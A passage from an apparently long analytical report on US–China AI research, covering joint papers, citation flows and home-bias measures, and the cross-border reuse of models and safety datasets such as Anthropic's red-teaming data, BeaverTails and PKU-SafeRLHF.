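The evidence for a split since 2022 is harder to judge. A split could mean that the two countries write fewer papers together, that joint papers make up a smaller share of their output, or that other countries are working more with one of the two than the other. The article's abstract describes the split but gives no figure for any of these. A large fall in the number of joint papers seems doubtful up to 2024. Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, summarises an analysis of data to 2024 by the research technology company Digital Science, in which China was still the strongest AI collaborator of the United States,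 Britain and the European Union. The four researchers who identified the phases wrote in East Asia Forum (2025) that US–China research partnerships remained the largest in the world.

Two countries that produce a lot of research can be each other's biggest partner and still write fewer papers together than their size would predict. Gallo and colleagues compare real links with a null model and find the United States and China polarised in both collaboration and citation. A relative split of this kind best fits the other evidence. The figures for 2024 and 2025 will change as databases add missing papers and affiliations, which is how the dip after 2019 disappeared.

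Zhang and colleagues attribute the changes increasingly to political intervention and industrial strategy. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but also with the pandemic and the growth of China's own research capacity. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours engagement with China, reports that US–China co-authorship across science has fallen by about 20% in recent years, with the largest drops in sensitive areas of engineering. A pandemic would not affect sensitive subjects more than others, so this pattern supports a political cause, though not necessarily in AI.

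In the life sciences, collaborations with China declined markedly after the US National Institutes of Health began investigating hundreds of scientists in 2018, mostly over resources from China, according to a study by Jia and colleagues cited in *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024). Scientists interviewed for the study said the investigations had made them reluctant to start or continue such work.

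### Does collaboration earn the extra citations?

AlShebli and colleagues wanted to know what harm such policies might do. They took about 5.4 million AI papers published between 2000 and 2021 from Microsoft Academic Graph, a publication database, and assigned each one to its last author's country. A paper counted as joint if the last author was in one of the two countries and at least one co-author was in the other. A paper with American and Chinese co-authors whose last author was in Toronto didn't count.

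AlShebli and colleagues measured impact as the citations a paper received in its first two years. Joint papers have larger teams and, when led from China, more often come from top institutions, so a plain comparison would have favoured them. The researchers therefore compared each joint paper with papers from the same year that had the same team size and last-author affiliation but no co-author from the other country.

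| Papers led from | Compared with similar papers without the other country |
|---|---|
| China, with American co-authors | More citations throughout 2000–2021 |
| United States, with Chinese co-authors | No difference in the first decade, significantly more citations in the last five years |

Papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers attract more citations, but this could be because of who collaborates and not the collaboration itself. In AlShebli and colleagues' data on migration, AI scientists who had moved from the United States to China wrote 54% of their later papers with American co-authors, compared with 2.8% for similar scientists in China who had not moved. Scientists who had moved from China to the United States wrote 42% of theirs with Chinese co-authors, compared with 1.5% for other AI scientists in the United States. The migrants were also more experienced, productive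 and highly cited than those who had not moved. Joint papers therefore come disproportionately from a group that would probably attract more citations anyway.

The researchers compared joint and other papers with the same last author to test whether better senior authors explained the joint papers' citation advantage. To get enough pairs, they had to allow publication dates up to two years apart. The advantage remained, so better senior authors can't be the whole explanation.

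A professor may save foreign partners for her most promising papers. Suppose she leads ten papers, of which three will get 20 citations each and seven will get 5 each, whoever works on them. She brings American co-authors into two of the stronger papers and one of the weaker ones. Her joint papers then average 15 citations and her other seven average about 7, so collaboration appears to double the citations even though it added none. The joint papers may also be cited more because of who else worked on them, since she might send her most talented student to Berkeley for a year.

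Another explanation is home bias. To test it, AlShebli and colleagues excluded American citations of papers led from the United States and Chinese citations of papers led from China, and the trends held. This removes only part of the bias, because a joint paper has a home audience in both countries. An American-led paper with co-authors in Shanghai can still get more citations from their Chinese colleagues than an all-American paper would. Counting only citations from third countries would be a fairer test.

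In the most persuasive check, which doesn't use citations, joint papers appeared at higher rates in five leading AI conferences, where reviewers can't see the authors' names. This suggests that the papers are better on average, or at least closer to what reviewers want, and aren't simply better known. But the check compares raw rates, without the matching for team size and institution, so it can't show that working together made the papers better.

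Joint papers with other countries have the advantage too. China's papers with India, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada had more impact than its papers with the United States, while America's most impactful partner was China. AlShebli and colleagues suggest that the United States may have more to lose from restrictions on collaboration, but that follows only if the partnerships cause the higher citation counts. A better test would be whether pairs of researchers whom a policy had separated, for reasons unrelated to their work, later wrote papers with less impact than those of similar pairs who kept collaborating.

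The citation advantage of joint papers affects comparisons between the two countries, whatever its cause. ETO credits a joint paper to both countries, so if joint safety papers are also cited more than average, they make up a larger share of each country's top-cited articles than of all its articles. A fall in the number of joint papers could then lower both countries' shares of the top-cited articles.

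### Joint papers on AI safety

AlShebli and colleagues' data cover all of AI and stop in 2021, before most research on the safety of large language models. The closest thing to a published measure of joint safety papers is a chart by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. They used ETO's data to calculate how often American safety researchers wrote with colleagues in each foreign country. China overtook Britain as the largest partner in 2017 and was still ahead in 2022, the last year with complete data. However, most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

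The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) also provides data on joint safety papers for other pairs of countries in its tracker. There seems to be no published count of joint papers on alignment alone, or on frontier safety as Concordia AI defines it. Because ETO defines safety so broadly, China's first place is weak evidence of who works together on the risks of advanced AI.

ETO counts 6,772 safety articles with Chinese authors for 2019–2024. If 12% of them had American co-authors, the upper limit that Min and colleagues give for Chinese AI papers in general, there would be about 800 joint papers. If the share were 22%, as in Shrestha and colleagues' papers on bias, there would be about 1,500. These totals would equal 7% and 13% of the American safety articles. Both shares come from other bodies of research, so the real number could fall outside this range, but a few hundred joint papers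 a year at most seems plausible.

Joint papers are probably spread unevenly across safety topics. Bucknall and colleagues compared the national security risks of cooperating in four areas. They judged verification (checking claims about an AI system) and shared protocols well suited to cooperation between rivals. They considered tests for dangerous capabilities riskier, because designing them may require sharing knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. They didn't count papers by area, but if researchers and their universities see the risks the same way, there should be fewer joint papers on biological weapons tests than on adversarial examples.

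### How joint papers blur citation flows

Whole counting credits a joint paper's references to both countries, which distorts citation flows most when a joint team cites itself. If researchers at Peking University and Berkeley write a paper together in 2022 and cite it in another joint paper in 2024, that single reference counts as a Chinese citation of both Chinese and American work, and as an American citation of both. It adds one to all four flows, even if nobody outside the team has read either paper.

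Joint papers can change which country appears to depend more on the other's research. In a hypothetical example, 900 papers written only by Chinese researchers give 40% of their references to American work, while 1,900 papers written only by American researchers give 4% to Chinese work. Joint papers give 50% to American work and 20% to Chinese work, partly because researchers on each side cite their own colleagues. All the papers have equally long reference lists.

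| Invented case | Chinese references to American work | American references to Chinese work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 joint papers | 41% | 4.8% |
| 300 joint papers | 42.5% | 6.2% |

When the number of joint papers triples, the American figure for citations of Chinese work rises by more than a quarter, while the Chinese figure for citations of American work barely changes. Citation between the two countries then looks more mutual, but American teams without Chinese partners cite exactly as much Chinese work as before. If joint papers became rarer, the American figure would fall, and American researchers would seem to have lost interest in Chinese research.

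Assigning each paper to the last author's country, as AlShebli and colleagues do, avoids double counting but treats a Berkeley student's citations as Chinese if her supervisor is in Beijing. A cleaner method is to put joint papers in their own category and calculate citation flows only between papers with authors in China but none in the United States and papers with authors in the United States but none in China. This shows whether researchers who don't work together cite each other, though it leaves out the papers whose authors have certainly been in contact.

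## Who cites whom in American and Chinese AI research

No country-to-country citation table limited to AI safety or alignment papers seems to have appeared by October 2026, though a dissertation or supplement could contain one. Shrestha and colleagues came close for AI bias. They counted how often their 692 papers cited one another, so they must know which papers cite which. But they used those citations to compare topics, and for countries they report total citations, whatever their source.

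The evidence in this section therefore describes AI as a whole, and where AI studies don't separate the two directions, all of science.

### Where each country's citations come from

Min and colleagues studied 712,878 AI papers from 2000 to 2019. They used DBLP, an online index of computer science publications, and kept only papers for which they could identify every author's country. They counted the citations each paper received from journal and conference papers within two years and within five, and recorded which countries those citations came from. Leaving out citations from other sources would be a serious omission for safety research, where so much work circulates as preprints.

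American and Chinese AI papers each received more citations from their own country than from any other. Each country also cited the other's papers often, and Europe, South Korea and Japan cited both heavily. Chinese papers received at most half of their citations from abroad, while American papers received more than half. Min and colleagues suspect that the difference reflects the audience for Chinese work more than its quality.

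Citations of the best-known Chinese papers are split more unevenly between China and abroad. In *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research* (2022), CSET found that highly cited Chinese AI publications received 35% of their citations from outside China. Their foreign citations had risen steadily, but American papers still led in citations from abroad.

These percentages show who cites a country's papers, not whose papers its researchers cite, so a country's papers can be cited mostly at home and still draw heavily on foreign research. Suppose Chinese papers make 1,000 references, 300 of them to Chinese work and 500 to American work, and receive another 200 citations from abroad. Chinese papers then get 60% of their citations from home, which sounds insular, but half of their references are to American work.

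### How much of the home citation is bias

A country with many researchers will get many citations from home even if nobody prefers to cite work from their own country. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, tried to separate the effect of size from that of preference for science in general. They used 3.75 million articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 461 leading English-language journals, and the 202 million citations to them from anywhere in Web of Science. They divided each paper with addresses in several countries among those countries.

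Their benchmark works like a dartboard on which each country's area is its share of the world's papers. If a country writes 15% of the papers, then 15% of the citations to anyone's work should come from there, including citations to its own. Home bias is whatever exceeds that:

home bias = share of a country's citations that comes from home − its share of the world's papers

To correct the rankings, Qiu and colleagues scaled each country's home citations down to the benchmark level and left its foreign citations unchanged. The corrected total is therefore the original total multiplied by one minus the home bias. The rows below on expected share and corrected citations are calculated from their published figures.

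| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Citations received, 2000–2021 | 16.9 million | 81 million |
| Share from home | 57.2% | 37.1% |
| Share expected from size | 14.9% | 21.2% |
| Home bias | 42.3 points | 15.9 points |
| Corrected citations | about 9.8 million | about 68 million |

China falls from second place to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. China's home bias was the largest of any country in 18 of the 20 fields, including computer science, the field closest to AI. Iran's was larger in space science, and Brazil's was larger in pharmacology. Geographic distance and language did not explain China's home bias.

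In their correction, Qiu and colleagues treat all home citations above the benchmark as unearned, though some will be justified. They offer some evidence for this assumption. In countries with a strong home bias, home citations were less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic.

Using the shuffled citation network described earlier, Deng and colleagues find that China's home bias is no stronger than that of other large producers and has been shrinking, whereas Qiu and colleagues find it exceptional and growing. They disagree about the trend partly because Qiu and colleagues subtract the expected share of home citations from the real share, while Deng and colleagues divide the real share by the expected one. For example, a hypothetical country might grow from 2% of the world's papers to 25% while its share of home citations rises from 20% to 60%. If its expected share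 equals its share of the world's papers, its home bias rises from 18 to 35 percentage points by subtraction but falls from 10 to 2.4 by division.

| Invented country | Expected | Real | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2% | 20% | 18 points | 10 |
| Late | 25% | 60% | 35 points | 2.4 |

The bias has nearly doubled when measured by subtraction but has fallen by three quarters when measured by division. The ratio was almost certain to fall, because a country with 25% of the papers can't have a ratio above 4 even if it receives no foreign citations.

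The formulas don't explain the disagreement about the level, though, because dividing Qiu and colleagues' figures still gives a ratio of about 3.8 for China, compared with 1.75 for the United States. Timing probably explains some of the disagreement. Chinese output grew so fast that China's average share of papers over 22 years understates its share of the later papers, which contain a large share of the citations. Deng and colleagues' shuffle avoids this problem by keeping publication years fixed. They also include far more journals and credit each paper only to its first author's country.

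Deng and colleagues' result on references is the more useful one for judging dependence. Over the past decade, Chinese papers have come to cite proportionally more Chinese work and less foreign work. The domestic share of their references is now close to the American share and higher than that of the other large producers. Growth in Chinese output accounts for much of the rise.

### The two directions measured separately

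The clearest result on who cites whom covers all of science from 2000 to 2022. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 39 million publications from 95 countries. Researchers in Boston might rarely cite researchers in Chengdu because of distance, or because few people anywhere cite work from Chengdu. To isolate the effect of the country itself, the study compares 3,794 cities and adjusts for the distance between each pair and for how much attention each city attracts in general.

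Researchers in both countries strongly preferred to cite work from their own country. Chinese papers tended to cite American papers far more than the reverse, and American papers showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese ones. This pattern held across disciplines. Distance had hardly any effect on international citations, so it doesn't explain the pattern. The NCSES intensities for 2020 are consistent with these findings.

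This pattern extends beyond American researchers. Across all the countries in the study, the preference for citing Chinese work rose over time but stayed negative, while the preference for citing American work was consistently strong. That looks more like a general difference in status than a result of rivalry between the two governments.

Americans might cite Chinese papers less because the papers are of lower quality. Chemistry is a useful test of this explanation because Chinese chemists have long excelled. *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2022) reports that, in the raw data, Chinese chemistry articles received half as many American citations as articles from other countries. Deng and colleagues, summarising this research, say that a gap remains after controlling for quality. Qiu and colleagues conclude that American researchers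 build less readily on Chinese work than on other foreign work.

*AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) reports that Chinese AI patents have much stronger citation links to American AI patents than other Chinese patents do. In language processing, machine learning and speech, the links are several times as strong. Chinese AI patents are also less connected than other Chinese patents to American technology outside AI, so the link is specific to AI. The comparison doesn't cover American patents citing Chinese ones.

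### Gallo and colleagues' two poles

Gallo and colleagues ask whether the tie between the United States and China in AI research is as strong as one would expect from their size. They collected 1,992,760 AI articles published between 1990 and 2021 from OpenAlex, along with 1,239,696 papers, published up to 2023, that cite those articles but aren't about AI. For each year they built one network of joint papers and one of citations. In the citation network, an arrow from one country to another is weighted by the number of times papers from the first cite papers from the second.

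They then needed to know how heavy each link would be by chance. Many random networks would fit a given set of national totals, and the maximum-entropy method picks the probability distribution over networks that assumes the least beyond those totals. It maximises the entropy

S = −Σ P(W) ln P(W)

where P(W) is the probability of network W, on condition that each country keeps, on average, its real number of partners and its real volume of exchange. The solution gives every country two numbers. Roughly, x governs how many partners a country has and y governs how much it exchanges with them. For countries i and j, the researchers' formula implies:

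chance that a link exists = xᵢxⱼyᵢyⱼ ÷ (1 − yᵢyⱼ + xᵢxⱼyᵢyⱼ)

average weight of an existing link = 1 ÷ (1 − yᵢyⱼ)

They drew 500 random networks per year from this distribution to compute the z-scores described earlier, which measure how many standard deviations the observed value is above or below the average of the random networks.

For joint papers, they called a tie significant if its z-score averaged more than 2 over 2017–2021.

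The random weights in this model vary so much that when the average is large, the standard deviation is nearly as large. If the model predicts 1,000 joint papers between two countries, the standard deviation is also about 1,000. A pair with no joint papers would then score about −1, and a pair would need about 3,000 to score 2. "Not significant" therefore covers everything from no joint papers to almost three times the expected number, and a shortfall between two large countries can never reach −2. The usual worry that z-scores make a tiny gap between two large countries look dramatic doesn't apply to this version of the test.

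Gallo and colleagues recognised that the extra variance would shrink their scores and ran two checks. In one, they used a regression to remove the part of each random link's weight that came from chance variation in the countries' totals. In the other, they generated 1,000 networks for each year by repeatedly swapping the ends of real links, which leaves every country's totals unchanged. In both checks, the United States and China still exchanged less than expected, and the gap grew more significant between 2000 and 2021.

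Since 2008, the United States and China have had more joint AI papers and more citations between them than any other pair of countries. Both numbers kept rising, but they stayed below the expected numbers, which rose faster.

The two poles appear in the ties with other countries. The United States had significant collaboration ties with 46 countries on several continents, while China had 17, mostly with neighbours or countries with strong historical links, such as Pakistan and Vietnam. Over time, Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the opposite. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both, and Gallo and colleagues see them as bridges. This is the least robust part of the result, because no country converged with both poles in the swapping check.

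Gallo and colleagues combine citations in both directions before testing, so they report no separate result for Chinese citations of American work or American citations of Chinese work. If chance predicted 1,500 citations each way and the actual total were 2,000, there could be 1,000 each way, or 1,800 Chinese citations of American work and 200 American citations of Chinese work. In the second case, Chinese authors would cite American work more than expected, and the whole shortfall would be on the American side. Wu and colleagues' findings make something like the second case more plausible, but they studied all of science.

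### A topic lag that reached zero

Min and colleagues also tried to measure imitation without using citations. They compared keywords from papers whose authors were all in China with keywords from papers whose authors were all in the United States. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of keywords the two lists share divided by the number of distinct keywords across both. If each list has 1,000 keywords and they share 500, the similarity is 500 ÷ 1,500, or about 0.33.

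For each year of American research, Min and colleagues looked for the Chinese year with the most similar keywords and treated the gap between the two as the lag. The lag averaged 5.6 years for 2000–2009 and was longest for 2007, when the American keywords best matched the Chinese keywords of 2016. It then fell from five years in 2010 to one in 2015 and zero in 2018. They conclude that China may have moved on to an independent path.

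The zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The data end in 2019, so the longest lag anyone could have found for American papers from 2018 is one year. The lag of one year for 2015 is more informative, because up to four were possible. (Min and colleagues also plotted the lag starting from the Chinese year, which avoids this limit, but the figures they quote start from the American one.)

Researchers in two countries can work on the same topics at the same time even if one group depends on the other's work. After deep learning took off, researchers everywhere adopted its vocabulary within a few years, and a Chinese team could have worked on the same problem as a Stanford team while taking most of its methods from American papers.

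### From all of AI to safety research

Relative to China, the United States produces a much larger share of safety research than of AI research as a whole, and that alone could change the balance of citations. The table below applies the NCSES intensities of 0.74 and 0.48 to ETO's article counts. The last column divides the share of Chinese references that would go to American papers by the share of American references that would go to Chinese papers. The single-year rows use the earlier estimates that assume steady growth.

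| Papers available to cite | American articles per Chinese article | Imbalance in reference shares |
|---|---|---|
| All AI, 2019–2024 | 0.57 | 0.9 to 1 |
| AI safety, 2019–2024 | 1.7 | 2.7 to 1 |
| AI safety, 2019 only | 3.3 | 5.1 to 1 |
| AI safety, 2024 only | 1.2 | 1.8 to 1 |

With the same citing habits, references between the two countries would be roughly balanced in AI as a whole and clearly one-sided in safety. The imbalance in safety would shrink quickly as Chinese output caught up, even if no American author became more interested in Chinese work. These are illustrations rather than estimates because the intensities come from all of science in 2020 and are based on fractional counts of papers, while ETO uses whole counts.

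Citation habits in safety research may differ from those in AI generally. CSET found that research clusters on AI ethics and safety contained a disproportionate share of the United States' highly cited and top-venue papers, whereas China's were concentrated in subjects such as computer vision and surveillance. If the most widely cited safety papers are mostly American, Chinese authors should cite American work more intensively in safety than in AI generally. Adversarial robustness could be an exception, because China now publishes more on it than the United States, which gives Chinese authors plenty of domestic work to cite. Li and colleagues found marked differences in collaboration and the spread of knowledge even among five broad subfields of AI, so an average for the whole field is a poor guide to any one part of it.

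Most of the data are also too old to cover recent safety research. Min and colleagues' papers and CSET's comparison end in 2019, Gallo and colleagues' AI articles in 2021 and Wu and colleagues' publications in 2022. Concordia AI's list of Chinese frontier safety papers begins in April 2023, so none of these studies can include any paper on it. Chinese safety output grew to nearly the American level in the years these datasets miss. Deng and colleagues' data run to 2025, but they cover all of science and measure how often a country cites itself, not which other countries it cites.

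## Papers that use the other country's models, datasets and benchmarks

Citation counts don't show whether a team trained its model on a foreign dataset or only mentioned it. To measure reliance, researchers have to identify the papers that used an open artifact, meaning a dataset, benchmark, model or code published for others to use. Large counts of this kind exist for AI models across science as a whole. There seems to be no count by country for safety datasets, so the best evidence comes from following particular datasets from one paper to the next.

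### Telling use from mention

The crudest way to tell whether a paper uses the work it cites is to look at where the citation appears, counting references in the introduction as background and those in the methods section as use. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, tried a rule like this among several methods and got the best results from a language model that read three sentences around each citation.

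Studies of citation purpose usually use a fixed set of labels. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025) uses a common scheme with three: background information, method and results comparison. "Method" covers the use of a method, tool, approach or dataset. A Chinese team's citation would therefore get this label whether the team trained a model on American data or only borrowed an American idea.

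Other schemes are less use here. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) sorts citations into supporting, contrasting and mentioning. A "supporting" citation may refer to work whose methods the authors used or to work whose findings happen to agree with theirs, so a high count of them wouldn't show use. The language model that assigned the labels also made a fair number of mistakes. Its agreement with the majority of three human readers was 0.60 on the kappa scale:

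κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If chance alone would make the two agree half the time, a kappa of 0.60 means that they agreed on 80% of the citations.

Trišović and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech group designed labels for citations of foundation models, which are large pretrained models that can be adapted to many tasks. A "background" citation only mentions a model, "usage" means running the model unchanged, and "customization" means changing its weights through further training. The team prompted a language model to take the role of the citing paper's author and classify how far the paper had used the cited model, then checked its answers against hand-labelled sentences. It mislabelled 2.8% of background sentences as usage and 1.8% as customization.

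These errors look small, but a paper counts as an adopter if even one of its sentences does. If the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly counting a paper that mentions models in n sentences and uses none of them is:

1 − (1 − 0.046)ⁿ

The chance of a false positive is about 5% for a paper with one citing sentence, 21% for a paper with five and 38% for a paper with ten. The FutureTech team estimated the real rate for papers with different numbers of citing sentences and subtracted the expected false positives. The team found that without this correction, its best tools would have overstated adoption by 22% and customization by 124%.

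Counting citations alone would have overstated adoption of foundation models by 160%. For every 100 papers that used a foundation model, about 260 cited one, so fewer than four in ten of the citing papers used the model. If the proportion is similar in safety research, a large share of the citations between the two countries are to work that the citing papers did not use. The proportion might also differ by country, in which case citation counts could mislead about which country relies more on the other, as well as by how much.

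The method can also miss uses of a model. If a paper cites a model once in its introduction and later runs it without citing it again, the method records only a background citation. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) avoids this by searching the full text of 21 million papers for the names of language models. Some names are ambiguous (most papers that contain the word "solar" are about energy, not the model SOLAR), so one classifier checks whether such a name refers to the model. A second checks whether the authors used the model, and a third removes statements in which authors disclose that a chatbot helped them write the paper. Of the 339,787 papers that contained a possible model name, 167,451 (about half) remained after all three checks.

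The classifier that detects use agreed with labels produced by another language model about 89% of the time. Dunivin also counts a paper if the classifier detects use in a single passage, so papers that mention many models risk being false positives, as in the FutureTech data.

### What the FutureTech comparison leaves open

The FutureTech database links 1,629 foundation models to 522,248 papers that cite them and records the country of each paper's authors. Trišović, Fogelson and Thompson (2026), in *Four Facts About U.S.-China AI Competition in Science*, used it to compare the two countries from 2012 to 2024. From 2020 to 2024, China and the United States accounted for about 53% of the model adoptions they found, split roughly equally. In 2024 China moved well ahead, both in running models unchanged and in customizing them. American papers used larger models, which by 2024 were on average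 2.2 times the size of those in Chinese papers. American papers that adopted models also had more scientific impact, even when the models were of similar size.

All four facts concern the countries where the models are used, not where they were made. China's lead in 2024 could mean that Chinese scientists were running many American models, which would make them more dependent, or that they were running Chinese ones. The database records a model's origin where available, so the team could probably settle this with one more table.

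The table would describe science in general, though, and be only a weak guide to safety research. Vision models make up 62% of the adoptions in the database, and in many fields the models were on average three to six years old when researchers used them. Much of the measured adoption must come from hospital or materials laboratories running old image classifiers. The data also stop in 2024, before most of the spread of Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

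### Llama in Chinese papers and Qwen in American ones

WIRED's analysis of NeurIPS papers, which counted 141 joint papers out of 5,290, also looked at which country's models the papers used. According to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026), WIRED found that Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta, was a key element in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions. It also found that Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, was part of more than 60 papers by American authors.

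Chinese papers that used Llama outnumbered American papers that used Qwen by about 1.7 to 1. This is much more even than the citation studies suggest, since they found that American papers show almost no tendency to cite Chinese ones. But the ratio doesn't account for how many papers each country had at the conference. If Chinese institutions had 2,500 papers and American ones had 1,500, to use invented numbers, Llama would appear in 4% of the Chinese papers and Qwen in 4% of the American ones, and the imbalance would disappear. If the totals were reversed, the shares would be 6.7% and 2.4%, and the imbalance would grow to about 2.8 to 1.

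Joint papers also complicate the counts. A paper about Qwen by a team from Berkeley and Tsinghua University presumably counts as a paper by American authors that uses a Chinese model. The conference had 141 joint papers, so a modest number of them could make up a good part of the 60. The two counts also cover only one family of models on each side. Chinese papers that use OpenAI's GPT models but not Llama rely on American work just as much, and they would be missing from the 100.

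Dunivin's data fill some of these gaps. Papers that use a single family of models are the most informative, because the researchers had to choose one. Dunivin estimated which kind of model they chose in 2026, adjusting for differences between research fields. The proprietary column below is calculated as the remainder.

| Papers using one model family, 2026 | Chinese open-weight | Other open-weight | Proprietary |
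|---|---|---|---|
| First or last author at a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% | 72.3% |

Nearly all the proprietary models used are American. GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude account for 54.4% of the single-family papers from 2026, and papers that used no open-weight model make up 56%. Researchers at Chinese institutions therefore still chose an American model about half the time, and probably somewhat more often, since the other open-weight families include Llama. Researchers with no link to China chose a Chinese open-weight model in about one in eleven papers.

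In 2023 the corresponding shares for Chinese open-weight models were 2.2% and 0.3%. Both groups have moved towards balance since then. The share choosing a Chinese open-weight model rose by about 35 percentage points among Chinese papers and by about 9 among unlinked papers. Most of the change came from Chinese researchers turning to domestic models, which makes China less dependent on foreign models without making other countries much more dependent on Chinese ones.

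The second row of the table covers all countries outside China, so the American figure could be higher or lower than 9.2%. The table leaves out papers whose first or last authors have Chinese names but work outside China, and these papers used Chinese open-weight models 15.4% of the time. Dunivin guesses who belongs in this group from the names and treats it as a noisy measure. Many of these authors must work at American universities, so leaving them out would understate the American figure.

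Missing affiliations are a bigger problem, because Dunivin could find a country for the first or last author of only 39.5% of the single-family Qwen papers from 2026. Open-weight models appear in 44% of all single-family papers from that year but in about 36% of those with a known country. The table therefore probably understates the use of Chinese models, though it isn't clear for which group of authors.

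Dunivin counts a model as Chinese if its developer has its headquarters in China, so a model from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as American. This matters less, but it is similar to the problem with Concordia AI's list of research groups.

Figures from Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models, show a much larger Chinese presence. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025* reports a Stanford analysis in which 63% of the new fine-tuned models on the site in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. OODA Loop's *China leapfrogs US in global market for open AI models* reports a study by MIT and Hugging Face in which new open models from China had 17% of downloads over a year, compared with 15.8% for those from American developers. These figures are good evidence that people build on Chinese models, but they don't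 separate American users from Chinese ones, and an unknown share of the activity comes from companies and hobbyists.

### From Anthropic's questions to Peking University's labels

Models are the easiest artifacts to count because they have distinctive names. Safety research also depends on datasets, and two groups of datasets show how researchers reuse them.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) introduced a dataset of attacks on Anthropic's own language models. Red teaming means trying to provoke a model into harmful output to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's Societal Impacts and Alignment groups created the data and released it for other researchers, noting that few such datasets were public. The company had already published its helpful-and-harmless data, about 160,000 samples in which people chose the more helpful or the more harmful of a model's responses. Developers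 use choices like these in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A year later Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, built a preference dataset at Peking University. They describe where its parts came from:

| Part of BeaverTails | Source |
|---|---|
| Questions | Over 28,000 red-team prompts from Anthropic's dataset and one other |
| Answers | Alpaca-7B, a model that Stanford researchers built on Llama |
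| Harm categories | 14, with definitions that draw on earlier research, including Anthropic's |
| Labels and rankings | More than 70 crowdworkers whom the team engaged |

Anthropic's data consist of conversations, so the Peking team took only the opening question from each and added some context where a question was too short to make sense. They then had Alpaca write several answers to each question. The first release has about 7,700 questions and the larger one has 16,851.

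Ji and colleagues' own contribution is in the last row. Crowdworkers first judged whether each answer, read together with its question, was harmless in all 14 categories. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A clear and accurate recipe for an illegal drug can rank first for helpfulness and last for harmlessness, which a single ranking would hide. Ji and colleagues believe theirs was the first dataset to separate helpfulness from harmlessness. It has labels for 333,963 question–answer pairs and 361,903 pairs of rankings on each measure.

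*BeaverTails*, a dataset from a team in Beijing, took its provocative questions from Anthropic, which had published a set written by people. The team could have written its own at more expense. Stanford's model was convenient because it gave plenty of bad answers to rank. The labels and the idea of separating them were the team's own. A citation table would record all this as one reference to Anthropic's red-teaming paper. *BeaverTails* cites that paper as background on safety work, as the source of the questions and as an inspiration for its harm categories, so a classifier that labels each sentence would find both mention and use.

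By contrast, models generated 77.6% of the prompts in the same university's later dataset, according to *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024). The researchers wrote examples by hand, kept 30 for each category of harm, and gave them to two language models along with rules for grading severity. One of the two, Alpaca3-70B, then added background to the prompts to make them longer and more varied. Judging by its name, it is a version of Meta's Llama 3. So the Peking researchers needed fewer of other people's questions, but probably still used a model of American origin to write new ones. The review in *SafetyPrompts* found a wider trend towards datasets made entirely by models.

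### What later papers take from the Peking data

Four papers from 2024 to 2026 illustrate how the Peking datasets can be used. They don't show how many American teams use the datasets, because that would take a count by author institution.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) borrows the least of these papers. It fine-tunes on prompts from the training part of an early version of PKU-SafeRLHF and evaluates on prompts from the test part. Neither step uses the crowdworkers' judgements, which are the expensive part of the dataset. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) studies how to keep a language model safe during fine-tuning. It combines BeaverTails with 2,483 instruction–response pairs from an earlier project, Safety-Tuned Llamas.

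*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) relies on the Peking team much more heavily. Where a base model can't answer questions well enough, the researchers first train it on BeaverTails. They then score the results with two models from the Peking project, one that rates helpfulness and one that rates harm. They also compare answers head to head, using the Peking team's prompts and scoring rubric but with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the judge instead of GPT-4. The methods in this paper are therefore judged by a Chinese definition of harm, applied partly by an American model. Depending on another team's measures seems to me a deeper kind of reliance than depending on its training data, since a bad measure can make a useless method look good.

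*Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) pairs a model from one country with a dataset from the other in each of its two experiments. It trains Alpaca-7B on 10,000 samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. A study that counted only datasets or only models would record only half of these resources.

Papers can also reuse the other country's work indirectly, through a dataset that incorporates it. If a team in Boston trained a model on BeaverTails and cited only Ji and colleagues, a database would record an American paper using a Chinese dataset, although many of the questions in that dataset came from a company in San Francisco. Crediting only the first source would be no better, because it would ignore the Peking team's labels. For an accurate count, somebody would have to read the papers and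 record both links, noting which part of the dataset came from where.

*SafetyPrompts* examined which safety datasets are used in the publications that accompany new language models and in popular benchmarks. It found that the choices were idiosyncratic and covered only a small fraction of the 144 datasets available. Counting the safety datasets each country publishes is therefore a poor way to tell whose datasets developers test with.

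### Testing a foreign model and adopting a foreign method

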